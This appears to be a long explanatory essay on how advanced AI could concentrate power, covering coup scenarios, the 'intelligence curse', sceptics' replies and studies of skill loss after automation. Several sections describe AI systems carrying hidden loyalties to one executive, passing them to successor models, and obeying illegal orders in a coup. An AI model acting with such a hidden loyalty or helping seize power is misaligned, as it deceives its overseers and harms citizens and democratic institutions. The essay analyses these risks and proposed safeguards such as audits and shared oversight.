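Replacing people with machines could make an unlawful order much more likely to succeed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the order succeeds only if all of 20 people carry it out, and each complies with probability 0.9, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 comply is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%, so the order usually fails even though each person is likely to comply. If machines that always comply replace 15 of the people, the order depends only on the remaining five, and its chance of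 success rises to about 59%.

It also matters whom the ruler replaces. Suppose instead that 15 of the 20 people each comply with a probability of 0.98, and the other five each comply with a probability of 0.65. All 20 then comply about 9% of the time. Replacing the 15 more compliant people raises this only to 12%, but replacing the other five raises it to 74%. A ruler might therefore gain more by automating an electoral commission or an auditor's office than by automating the whole postal service.

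These figures hold only if people decide independently, which they seldom do. Officials share training, hear the same rumours and watch one another. A ruler gains less from replacing them with obedient machines when they already tend to act alike. In the extreme case, where everyone copies whoever decides first, the chance that all 20 comply is 90%, whether or not 15 of them are replaced.

The requirement that everybody comply is also strict. If any 15 of the 20 were enough, independent people would carry out the order about 99% of the time. A single refusal would then achieve nothing unless others refused too. Forethought cites the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973 as a case of officials refusing an order. President Nixon's attorney general and then his deputy refused to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate, but the next official in line dismissed him. The refusals still mattered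 because the public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. If machines had simply carried out the order, there would have been no refusals to alert the public.

Designers could, however, build machines to refuse unlawful orders. The table shows how this changes the first example, in which everyone must comply and the five remaining people decide independently.

| Who fills the other 15 posts | Chance that the order succeeds |
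|---|---|
| People who decide independently | 12% |
| Machines that always comply | 59% |
| Copies of one model with a 50% chance of complying | 30% |
| Three unrelated models, five copies of each, with a 50% chance per model | 7% |
| Copies of one model with a 5% chance of complying | 3% |

The table treats copies of the same model as acting alike, so 15 copies amount to one decision. If that model has a flaw, or somebody tampers with it, all 15 fail together. Three unrelated models give three separate chances of a refusal. But even one model would be a stronger check than 15 people if it refused reliably enough. Automation could therefore strengthen the check on a ruler, provided the ruler couldn't choose or alter what the machines refuse.

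### Whom the machines would obey

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that surpasses the best human experts in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, among other fields, and that can control robots. They acknowledged in April 2025 that this was far beyond the systems of the time. They estimate that if such AI used computing power as efficiently as a human brain, a company could run millions or even billions of copies by 2030. They describe three ways it would make a coup easier, even in an established democracy.

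An AI workforce might be loyal to the head of an institution, though only in the sense that the systems put that person's orders first. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots to replace soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both him and the law, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots would carry out an illegal order. In another scenario, managers at an AI company reject ethical limits on its AI engineers because these would slow the work, and the company ends up with systems that will do anything that isn't illegal.

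These scenarios do not require anyone to be planning a coup when the machines arrive. Leaders have legitimate authority, and it is hard to say in advance what a machine should do when, for instance, a president and a court disagree about what the law requires. A machine may also lack the information needed to identify an unlawful order, and people could give it false information.

Armies tend to buy new technology slowly. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that this made her more worried, in reply to the objection that it leaves plenty of time to get this right. An army used to moving slowly may never develop good habits for vetting AI, and a crisis may then force it to buy a great deal at once. She would prefer a steady, moderate pace.

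AI systems might also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve the public or an institution while working for one person. Forethought's researchers think that person would most likely be an executive at a leading AI company. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, a hidden loyalty might pass from one generation to the next, and eventually into systems that governments and armies buy. In 2025 the researchers thought hiding such a loyalty would be very hard, since the deceptive systems that experimenters had built were crude and easy to expose. Detection would become harder if one company were far ahead, because only its own AI might be good enough to inspect its products.

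The third danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems. They could use these systems to plan a political strategy, find gaps in a constitution or hack and take over military machines. They might not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stood aside. Exclusive access would also make the other two dangers worse. A head of state could get expert advice on which systems to buy, and an executive could hide a loyalty in a system so well that no one else could find it.

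These scenarios show how a coup might work, but they don't establish how likely one is. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call the risk "alarmingly high". Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats radical economic concentration and the breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, unlikely but very serious, and thinks AI might also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, are pessimistic about much else but unsure whether AI armies would make coups easier. A coup would need fewer people's cooperation, but programmers could code limits on who may give the machines which orders, and those limits might hold better than human customs do.

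### Safeguards against a coup

Forethought's proposed safeguards address the weaknesses in the refusal example. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert a hidden loyalty or evade a developer's security. No single person should command enough military machines to stage a coup, so orders should pass through several officers or need several approvals. Armies should buy from several suppliers that don't all use the same company's AI to design their products, because a flaw in that AI could reach every weapon. Forethought tentatively suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens. It also wants such weapons to have a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement.

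Other measures are meant to catch cheating. Independent auditors would examine a model, its training data and the code that produced it for signs of a hidden loyalty. AI companies would need security that works even against their own chief executives. Staff, legislators from all the main parties and outside experts would know what the best systems can do, who is using them and for what purpose.

Sharing the capabilities themselves is harder, because a system that can design weapons is dangerous whether one person has it or everyone does. Forethought recommends letting several government bodies oversee military systems, giving hacking tools first to the people who defend vital networks, and sharing strategic advice widely, since it seems to do less harm when many people have it. A single national AI project would make theft and reckless racing less likely, but it would also give a would-be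 dictator just one organisation to capture. The researchers would avoid such a project unless other dangers made it necessary.

A leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could presumably remove many of these safeguards first. Forethought's researchers accept this but reply that a government can't rewrite a supplier's contract on its own, and that other powerful people would resist losing their own access to information. They also suspect that many coup leaders are opportunists who would only try if the means were already within reach. That seems the best reason to adopt safeguards early, before those who might abuse the machines know they will have the chance.

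### When income no longer comes from people

A ruler can also neglect people without staging a coup. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in money, through taxes and profits, and can affect who holds power, by voting or threatening to revolt. A state that lives on income tax has good reason to build schools, because educated people earn more. A company that needs scarce programmers pays them well and offers perks such as free laundry.

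*The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, compares income from AI with income from oil. Both require huge investments, tend to end up under the control of a few companies and governments, and can fund a state that asks little of its citizens, as oil already does in some countries. Countries rich in oil or minerals often do worse by their people than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to weaken the incentive to serve citizens in the same way. They expect the effect to be stronger because AI does not run out, whereas the prospect of oil running out gives rulers some reason to develop other industries.

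Drago and Laine argue that a state which earns nothing from educated workers has no financial reason to pay for schools, even if most parents would rather have a human teacher for their children. They are answering the common objection that some jobs will survive because customers want a human being.

Not all oil states suffer from the resource curse. Oman and Equatorial Guinea have had similar resource income per person, and a single autocrat ruled each country for decades from the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute generous welfare in countries like Oman to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would last, because AI could spot nearly every serious threat early and cheap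 drones could defeat an armed uprising.

Norway is the more hopeful example. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its national fund is now worth over 300,000 dollars per citizen. This suggests that a country can keep sharing the money if its institutions are strong before the money arrives. But oil provides only about 30% of Norway's state revenue, compared with about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Hadshar points out that this difference might matter more than the institutions, and she expects AI to eventually provide nearly all revenue. With so few comparable countries, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

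The comparison with oil states does at least suggest measuring how heavily governments rely on taxes from AI companies. Drago and Laine would take it as a warning if that reliance came to match oil states' reliance on oil. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country. But such a shift would remove only governments' financial reason for looking after people. If elections still decided who governed, politicians would have to please voters who paid no tax, as they please pensioners now. The argument therefore needs a further reason to think that votes would lose their power.

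Drago and Laine don't think the curse is inevitable. They want to protect societies against AI disasters so that fear of them doesn't become an excuse for central control. They also propose building AI that makes people more useful instead of replacing them, giving ordinary people AI that they control, and making governments more democratic before the incentives change.

### A slower route that keeps the elections

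Hadshar describes how votes might lose their force. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she says she is very worried about violent seizures of power, but she gives more weight to wealth and public confusion than her co-author Davidson does. She thinks the danger is greatest when all three combine.

At present, even a billionaire has trouble getting more work done by spending more money. Suitable people are hard to find and may dislike the task, large organisations become unwieldy, and raising a new generation of workers takes many years. With AI labour, an owner could buy more computing power and run more copies. Wealth would then buy far more work, and that work would bring in more wealth and influence. This would be a threat only if some people gained more from AI than others. Hadshar expects that to happen, with the rich having much more computing power and the leading developers keeping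 the best systems some way ahead.

Most people don't want a tiny group to rule them, but they would have to notice it gaining power before they could unite against it. Hadshar fears that AI may change the world too quickly for people to follow, and that those who benefit may deliberately spread confusion and weaken the tools people use to understand events.

She imagines an American future in which elections continue, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of AI systems, which the big technology companies run and have biased in their own favour. Hardly anyone has a job, so candidates compete by promising bigger payments from the state, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs set foreign policy, decide what to invest in and influence what everyone else believes.

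Hadshar's interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, doubted that people who had fought for decades to win the vote would give it up, and pointed out that the unemployed and the retired vote now, although they earn little for the state. Hadshar agreed that the United States probably wouldn't abolish the vote, and that people have moral reasons for sharing power. But she isn't confident that those reasons will last, because only a minority of the world's people live in democracies and AI could change people's beliefs quickly and strangely. Anyone who did seize power might also be less likely than most to hold democratic values.

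The scenario would be hard to recognise while it was happening, because from outside it might look like an ordinary democracy whose voters were pleased with their governments. One sign would be that popular policies failed, election after election, whenever the AI companies opposed them, though well-funded industries sometimes block popular policies already. Hadshar herself says that if AI never improved beyond the systems available when she wrote, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the historical range.

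### What people lose under a generous elite

Hadshar expects governments to share at least some of the new wealth, perhaps generously within rich countries and hardly at all beyond them. But even a generous income would leave people unfree in Philip Pettit's sense if it depended on the goodwill of an elite that no one could check.

Hadshar values labour partly because nobody can confiscate it, so workers can strike if their employers halve their wages. People who live on payments from the elite have no work to withhold. They would be secure only if elections or courts could still overrule the elite, but then the elite's power would be checked and its generosity would matter less.

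A generous elite might also leave people with little say in what their society becomes. In the best outcome that Drago and Laine foresee without a change of course, the world resembles a richer, less equal Norway that hardly changes. Everyone lives well and no one need be afraid, but the elite makes every important decision. People born without capital can't hope to change anything beyond their own social circle, because money buys better work than any human talent can provide. Someone might be important because an uncle worked at OpenAI, as a medieval lord might be because an ancestor fought in the right battle.

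### Rivals, suppliers and technicians

One objection is that an elite would include rivals, since AI companies compete with one another and so do governments. They also need chips, electricity, buildings and repair workers, and anyone who supplies these could refuse. If this objection holds, no small group would have unchecked power.

Proponents of the argument reply that rivals may restrain each other without protecting anyone else. Drago and Laine expect the owners of land, energy, computing power and robots to go on trading among themselves, while firms that sell to ordinary people lose their customers. A power company would then be in a strong position, but it would be part of the elite. Competition would also push each rival to replace its staff, as it did with the food wholesalers.

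Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that the rivalry may not last. Once AI can do AI research, the leading company might improve its systems so quickly that the others never catch up, or a government might merge the companies for national security. Even if several companies stayed level, an executive or a senior official could still abuse a position inside one institution. But the researchers think the risk is significantly higher with only one leading project.

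*The Intelligence Curse* concedes that machines will need some technicians for a while, just as oil states need people to move the oil. But those states invest about as much as it takes to get the oil to the ports, and Drago and Laine expect better robots to reduce even the need for technicians. A ruler who depended on five thousand engineers would have to keep them happy, but could do that without consulting millions of other people.

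These replies are convincing about the public, since neither competition nor a need for specialists gives most people leverage. They are less convincing about rule by one small group. As long as the machines need chips or repairs from people the group doesn't control, those people can set terms, and they might use that leverage to protect others too. Continued rivalry is more likely to produce several elites that can't defeat one another. Orwell predicted much the same for the owners of the bomb. He thought that such a balance might prevent large wars, but that the people inside each super-state would be as powerless as if there were only one.

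## The case that societies can still withdraw and power will stay dispersed

Sceptics think that courts, voters, customers and the slowness of organisations will keep interrupting both the growth of dependence on machines and the concentration of power. They add that people have long depended on technologies without being ruled by them, and that AI will spread too widely for a few people to keep it to themselves.

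### Institutions as brakes

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a social researcher at Berkeley, answered Joy almost at once. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) argue that Joy saw a juggernaut without controls because he looked only at the technology. Governments, courts, professional bodies, markets and protest movements all help shape what becomes of an invention, but forecasters tend to leave them out.

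Their main example is nuclear power. In 1940 R. M. Langer, a physicist at Caltech, predicted that typewriter-sized reactors would power cars. As late as 1974, experts expected some 4,000 nuclear power stations in the United States by the end of the century. In *Don't Count Society Out*, a longer version of their reply, Brown and Duguid (2001) put the actual number at around 100, with no more on the way. Technical trouble explains part of the gap, but regulators, protesters, worried neighbours and rival producers of gas and coal also contributed. Something similar happened to genetically modified food. Aventis earned less than a million dollars from licensing StarLink, a modified maize, then had to spend hundreds of millions dealing with crops the maize had contaminated.

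Brown and Duguid say that futurists count "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. Kaczynski's passage is open to this criticism. A scandal, a strike or a lawsuit might change the course of events at any point between the day a firm lets a machine order its vegetables and the day a society cannot survive without machines.

They also think a warning can keep itself from coming true. By Thomas Malthus's arithmetic, the world's population should have grown 256-fold by 2000 and its food supply only ninefold, but population grew about sixfold and food kept pace. Brown and Duguid credit people like Malthus and Joy with rousing society to prevent what they predict, so Brown and Duguid's optimism depends on somebody acting on the warning. They call for new institutions on the scale of those Americans created in the early twentieth century, such as antitrust law and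 many civic associations, and they expect this to be very hard work. Another early critic, Toth-Fejel (2000), expected in *Why the future needs Bill Joy* that humanity would muddle through "with only a few major catastrophes".

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make a recent version of this case in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They complain that forecasters treat advanced AI as a universal solvent that will dissolve human institutions, and that these forecasters describe the institutions almost as crudely.

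The social checks in these examples worked on technologies people did not yet need. Protesters stopped power stations that nobody yet relied on, and a farmer could go back to ordinary maize the next spring. Brown and Duguid concede in a note that rich societies have become "remarkably dependent" on fragile computer networks. They set this aside because Joy's subject was the end of humanity, which losing the networks would not cause. They also count the user's ability to disconnect or shut down as a last line of defence, but leave open what happens when using it would do too much harm.

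Institutions also slow change largely because people do the work. A planning dispute takes years because officials read the files, judges hesitate and neighbours turn up to meetings. If AI systems wrote the objections, weighed them and drafted the decision, the dispute might be over in an afternoon. Kulveit and colleagues fear this loss of human participation. Brown and Duguid's remarks about machines have also aged badly. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way, and that computers were almost as far as ever from a five-year-old's command of language. The argument about institutions can hold without those remarks, but they were part of the reason for thinking that society had plenty of time.

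### Slow adoption and time to correct mistakes

The best-known sceptical position today gives a different reason to expect plenty of time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, and they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic new policies. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

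The forecast is based on the view that technologies take effect in four stages. First researchers improve the models, then companies turn them into products, then some people start using those products, and finally organisations rearrange themselves to take advantage of them, which is the slowest stage. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) uses the example of factories, which once ran on a single steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners who only swapped the steam engine for an electric one gained little. The gains came when they put power wherever they needed it and laid out the factory around an assembly line, which took 40 years and required new ways of training and hiring workers.

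AI agents also remain less dependable than their test scores suggest. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of its tasks, in which case a firm could safely give it only those. Or it might fail three times in ten at any task, which would make it nearly useless for unsupervised work. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

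Even a dependable agent may save less labour than people expect. Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work, and the rest is deciding what to build, delivering it and maintaining it. If so, an agent that did that third ten times faster would cut the total time by 30%, and one that did it instantly would cut the total by only a third.

If all this is right, societies will have years in which to notice mistakes. They will probably need that time, because even normal technologies have effects that people fail to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, observe that the harm some chatbots did to their users surprised most observers, whereas the manipulation of elections by AI, which many had predicted, had not materialised. Adoption would also be uneven. While some food wholesalers were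 dismissing their buyers, others would still be ordering by telephone and could take over part of the trade if the machines failed. *AI as Normal Technology* also points to fail-safes and circuit breakers, which can stop a system automatically, without waiting for a manager to decide.

The story of the wholesalers relied heavily on competition, and sceptics think this explanation is too simple. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* criticises people who dismiss every obstacle by citing "competitive pressures". A firm that wants to automate still has to deal with court cases, legal compliance, old software and political opposition, and so do its rivals.

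The electric factory, however, suggests that a slow change may be just as hard to reverse as a fast one. An owner who had only swapped engines could have gone back to steam within weeks. Once the owner had pulled out the belts, moved the machines and retrained the workers, a steam engine would have had nothing to drive. The old way of working therefore disappears during the stage that takes decades. Slow adoption gives people time to preserve a fallback, but over that time they may forget why they wanted one.

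*AI is not normal technology* objects on other grounds, arguing that even if the effects arrive gradually at first, AI need not keep behaving like earlier technologies. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035.

### What the progress of 2026 bears on

Kapoor and Narayanan's claim about the pace of economic change has held up so far. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted it in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), citing average economic growth, unemployment below 5% and rising employment even in jobs that had looked vulnerable. He disagrees with them about AI's dangers, because models develop abilities that their makers did not expect. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that someone who wants to misuse AI need not wait for companies to reorganise, so slow adoption does not protect against misuse.

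The framework allows models to improve much faster than organisations change, so fast progress in the models does not refute it. Such progress does give some reason to doubt the assumption that no sudden break is coming. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. The figure is a poor guide to the wider economy, because an AI company faces few of the obstacles that slow down a hospital and Anthropic is describing its own product. It still matters because AI that builds better AI might cause a sudden break.

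Narayanan said in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. He doubts that self-improving AI would bring one quickly, because it would have to replace the ideas of hundreds of thousands of researchers, and because delays outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials, would remain. An early test by his own project gives him some support. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions that human teams had answered but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, particularly as the models keep improving.

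The claim that people will stay in control now sounds more like advice than a forecast. Narayanan warned in the same lecture that using agents as black boxes will lead people to give up control gradually. He also described a "dependence spiral", in which people use AI for tasks they have not mastered and lose what little skill they had. A July 2026 essay by Narayanan and Akash Kapur, listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, is about the risk that AI will lock businesses in. The dependence case raises the same worries, but Narayanan thinks people can still resist, which he says will take policy, politics and a lot of hard work. He considers a future in which AI owns and runs companies catastrophic for democracy and human dignity even if the AI does nothing its designers would object to.

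### Dependence that nobody minds

Kevin Kilty, another of Joy's early critics, thought it was too late to worry about dependence. In *Bill Joy's Fears*, Kilty (2000) points out that the Earth could not support anything like its present population without technology, and that people have relied on crops and animals for thousands of years. He depended on Microsoft's software even to write his complaint, and did not consider this dependence a huge burden.

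Sewers make the point more strongly. A large city would soon face epidemics without them, but nobody believes that they govern it.

Infrastructure is tolerable partly because people can replace it piece by piece. If a grid has fifty power stations and can spare any five at a time, engineers can rebuild all fifty in ten rounds without a blackout. Water companies reline their pipes street by street, and farmers change their seed one field at a time. By this reasoning, Kaczynski was wrong to judge control by whether people can switch the whole system off. People control a system if they can inspect and change every part of it, even if losing all the parts at once would be ruinous.

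The owners of pipes or power lines could exploit people who cannot do without them. Governments have responded to this danger by taking over such companies or requiring them to serve every customer at regulated prices. A sceptic can reasonably ask why the same measures wouldn't work for AI.

Replacing a system piece by piece requires somebody who understands the pieces, which is already a problem with software. Common Dreams' *In Praise of the Typewriter*, an opinion piece that offers no measurements, describes vital services that run on old code almost nobody can read, which companies are now patching with AI-written code that few people fully understand. The difficulty is real, because an engineer who does not know what a component does cannot be sure that its replacement does the same.

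### Does the comparison survive when machines judge?

A power station does physical work, and people can check the results independently. They can see whether the lights are on, just as a chemist can test the water from a waterworks. When people delegate judgement, they may lose this independent check.

Suppose a bank lets a machine decide who gets a loan, and the machine wrongly refuses 200 of 1,000 applicants who would have repaid. The bank's records show the 800 good loans and any bad ones it made, but not the 200 good loans it didn't make, so the machine looks better than it is. If the bank replaces it with a newer machine that learns from the same records, the new one may well wrongly refuse the same sort of people.

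The bank could find the fault by lending to a few randomly chosen applicants it had refused and seeing whether they repay. That would cost a little money, and somebody would have to suspect a problem first. Some judgements cannot be tested this way. If a machine advises a government on how harshly to punish burglars, or on what children should learn, people disagree about what a good answer would be, and the results may take twenty years to show. People who have stopped thinking about such questions would find it hard to notice that the machine's advice had become bad.

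People already delegate judgement to one another. Most patients cannot check a surgeon's reasoning, yet surgeons do not rule them. But patients can get a second opinion from someone who trained elsewhere, courts can hear complaints, and surgeons sometimes need surgery themselves. People could get second opinions from machines too, if the machines did not all share the same training and mistakes.

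Narayanan gives sceptics a better answer. He argues that AI is much stronger at tasks whose results people can verify, and that people are shifting from doing such tasks to evaluating how well machines do them. He compares this to the move from rowing boats to steering ships. If people delegate only work they can check, delegated thinking will resemble infrastructure after all. But he also sees a temptation to delegate the checking. Some AI researchers want to automate peer review, in which they judge one another's papers, and he calls this a trap that would give AI control over the direction of research.

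The comparison with infrastructure therefore holds for a weather forecast, which people can check against the next day's weather, but not for a sentencing policy. Many decisions by governments and large companies fall somewhere between the two. Sceptics have a strong case as long as people keep enough independent judgement to evaluate what they have delegated, but the comparison with sewers gives no reason to expect that they will.

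### Technology that spreads

Sceptics who doubt that AI will concentrate power in an elite can point out that computing keeps getting cheaper and that open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, give many people access to considerable AI capability. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) that governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are common knowledge, and they think adversaries, especially states, can match the best models within months. They offer this as a reason not to rely on keeping dangerous AI secret, but it would make it just as hard for a company to keep its lead.

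Narayanan also argues, in slides for a World Bank conference, that defending against an imagined superintelligence would concentrate power in companies and governments. On this view, fear of AI could create the elite that Kaczynski predicted. Narayanan and Kapoor regard concentrated power and support for authoritarian rule as more pressing risks than human extinction, according to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Austin ML Journal Club's summary of their essay.

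A lead of a few months would matter little in most businesses, but in AI it could be enough for a coup. It could also become permanent if AI sped up AI research as much as Forethought's researchers fear. And since only other states and giant companies could afford to run the models in large numbers, ordinary people might gain only a choice of who has power over them.

Wide availability also makes one kind of withdrawal harder. A hospital can stop relying on a widely copied model, and having several alternatives would make that easier, but a society that discovered a danger in the model itself could not get rid of every copy. Sceptics who count on the spread of AI to prevent tyranny therefore have to be less confident that people can withdraw it.

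### The comfortable decline of the aristocracy

Another argument accepts that most people may lose power but denies that this would be so bad. In 1800 great landowners dominated British politics. Industry then enriched manufacturers and merchants, Parliament extended the vote, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws. But aristocrats as a class did not lose wealth in proportion to their loss of power, and some grew richer from the coal under their fields. They also benefited from new technology such as railways and anaesthetics. A group whose share of national income falls from 50% to 10% still doubles its income if the economy grows tenfold.

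The gains from industrialization eventually spread to more people. In *Dan Williams on Why AI (Probably) Won't Kill Us*, Yascha Mounk recalls the urban misery that Dickens described before industry made the world much richer. Williams, the philosopher he is interviewing, expects AI to bring a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in much less time.

In the comparison, today's public are the aristocrats, and the machines or their owners are the manufacturers. People whose labour was no longer worth anything could live on land, shares and savings, as many retired people do. The law would protect them, just as it now protects each person from everybody else, who could easily overpower that person.

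But the British aristocracy lost power to people who still needed one another. Mill owners needed workers and customers, and the courts that upheld their contracts also upheld a duke's title to his estate. People who owned machines that did all the work would not need others in this way. The example of retired people offers only uncertain reassurance, since their pensions are safe partly because they vote and because those still working expect to retire.

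Owning property may not keep people influential, even if the law still protects it. Suppose the public begins with 90% of all capital and earns 3% a year, while the owners of the best AI systems begin with 10% and earn 10% a year. If everyone reinvests everything, after fifty years the public is more than four times as rich as before, but its share has fallen to about a quarter. If the public has to live on its returns, its share falls much further. The optimist is right that the public need not be poor, but it would be relying on a group that owned most of the capital to keep respecting other people's property.

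Britain is also a favourable example. Russian landowners lost their estates after 1917, and many lost their lives. A British duke who could no longer block laws still had his seat in the Lords and the protection of the courts, so he moved closer to equality with his neighbours without becoming their subject. The analogy shows that a class can lose power and prosper, but not that people can stay free after losing all their means of resistance.

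### Four questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much comfort is worth to people who lack power, but much of it is about questions that evidence can help answer.

- Do people keep the skills they would need to take over again? The dependence case says that these skills fade once machines do the work. Sceptics expect people who supervise machines to stay competent, or to relearn quickly. Studies of people who lose a tool after a period of relying on it bear directly on this.
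- Can institutions withdraw a system that works and that others rely on? Those who fear dependence expect the cost to deter them, while sceptics expect staged replacement to keep it bearable. The relevant cases are systems that had already displaced the alternatives, since dropping a new product that few people use proves little.
- Do rulers still need the public? The fear of an elite depends on the answer being no, at least once machines can do enough of the work. Sceptics think elections, laws and rival powers would restrain rulers even then. Governments that have drawn their money or their armed force from somewhere other than their own people offer a partial test.
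- Who would hold a switch, and could anybody overrule them? People worried about dependence want someone to be able to stop a dangerous system. People worried about an elite fear whoever that is. Sceptics would rather have many small switches, in the hands of users, firms and regulators, which would work only if a fault showed itself to enough of them in time.

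## Do people lose the skills needed to take over again?

Engineers faced this question long before today's AI. Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who automate an industrial plant usually keep a human operator for emergencies, and that the operator then loses the practice needed to handle them.

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained that an experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and the output swings back and forth. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who spends long enough only watching the machine becomes a novice again. Something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator has to take over, so they need more skill than usual. People who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the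 process was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Watching the machine is hard too. Even a motivated person can't pay close attention to a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Making operators write down the readings doesn't help much, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than people, the operators can't check those decisions in real time. They may therefore not notice when they should switch the machine off, and may struggle to do its work once they have.

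Bainbridge also reported a concern that people monitoring automated plants were relying on skills from years of manual work, and that later operators would never have those skills. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly each shift, or training them on simulators, though simulators can't include faults that nobody has thought of. Operators get the least practice on machines that rarely fail, so those machines may need the most spending on training. Strauch's later review, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, credits Bainbridge with foreseeing problems that have since led to accidents.

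Bainbridge did not measure how quickly skills fade or how long they take to return, and both affect the cost of a shutdown.

### Doctors and pilots

The best-known measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Afterwards the system switched on automatically for some days and off for others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

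The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4%. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that the drop surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

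But the mix of patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 of these examinations in the second period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first. The detection rate also fell most in the two clinics where it had been highest, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway.

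Another result from the same study makes a change in patients a more plausible explanation. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. They may have lost more skill in three months than the AI could make up for, the second group of patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the difference could be chance. Advanced adenomas are more dangerous, and the number found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill in this way, and treats this one as an early signal.

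A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no significant loss of skill among doctors who stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres, which is less precise than counting adenomas because doctors judge size by eye. The six experienced doctors had a rate of 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Three of the experienced doctors got better and three got worse.

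The trial was larger than the Polish study but could still have missed a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a drop of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in the Polish study. The less experienced doctors had over a year to improve with ordinary practice, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

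Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors had perhaps grown careless on days without AI rather than lost the ability to recognize adenomas. That would be reassuring if AI were shut down, although an average over several months could hide poor performance in the first week.

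Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. *The enrichment paradox*, the mathematical model of skill loss, cites Casner and Schooler's finding that 38% of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness, roughly knowing where the aircraft is and what it is doing. According to the paper, pilots kept their manual skills and lost the mental ones they had delegated completely, which would fit Bainbridge's account of monitoring. But one of the two works it cites for this, by Haslbeck and Hoermann, has a title stating that automation "erodes fine-motor flying skills among airline pilots". The evidence that manual skills last better than mental ones is therefore weak. A failure rate also doesn't show how much skill anyone lost unless the same pilots took the test earlier.

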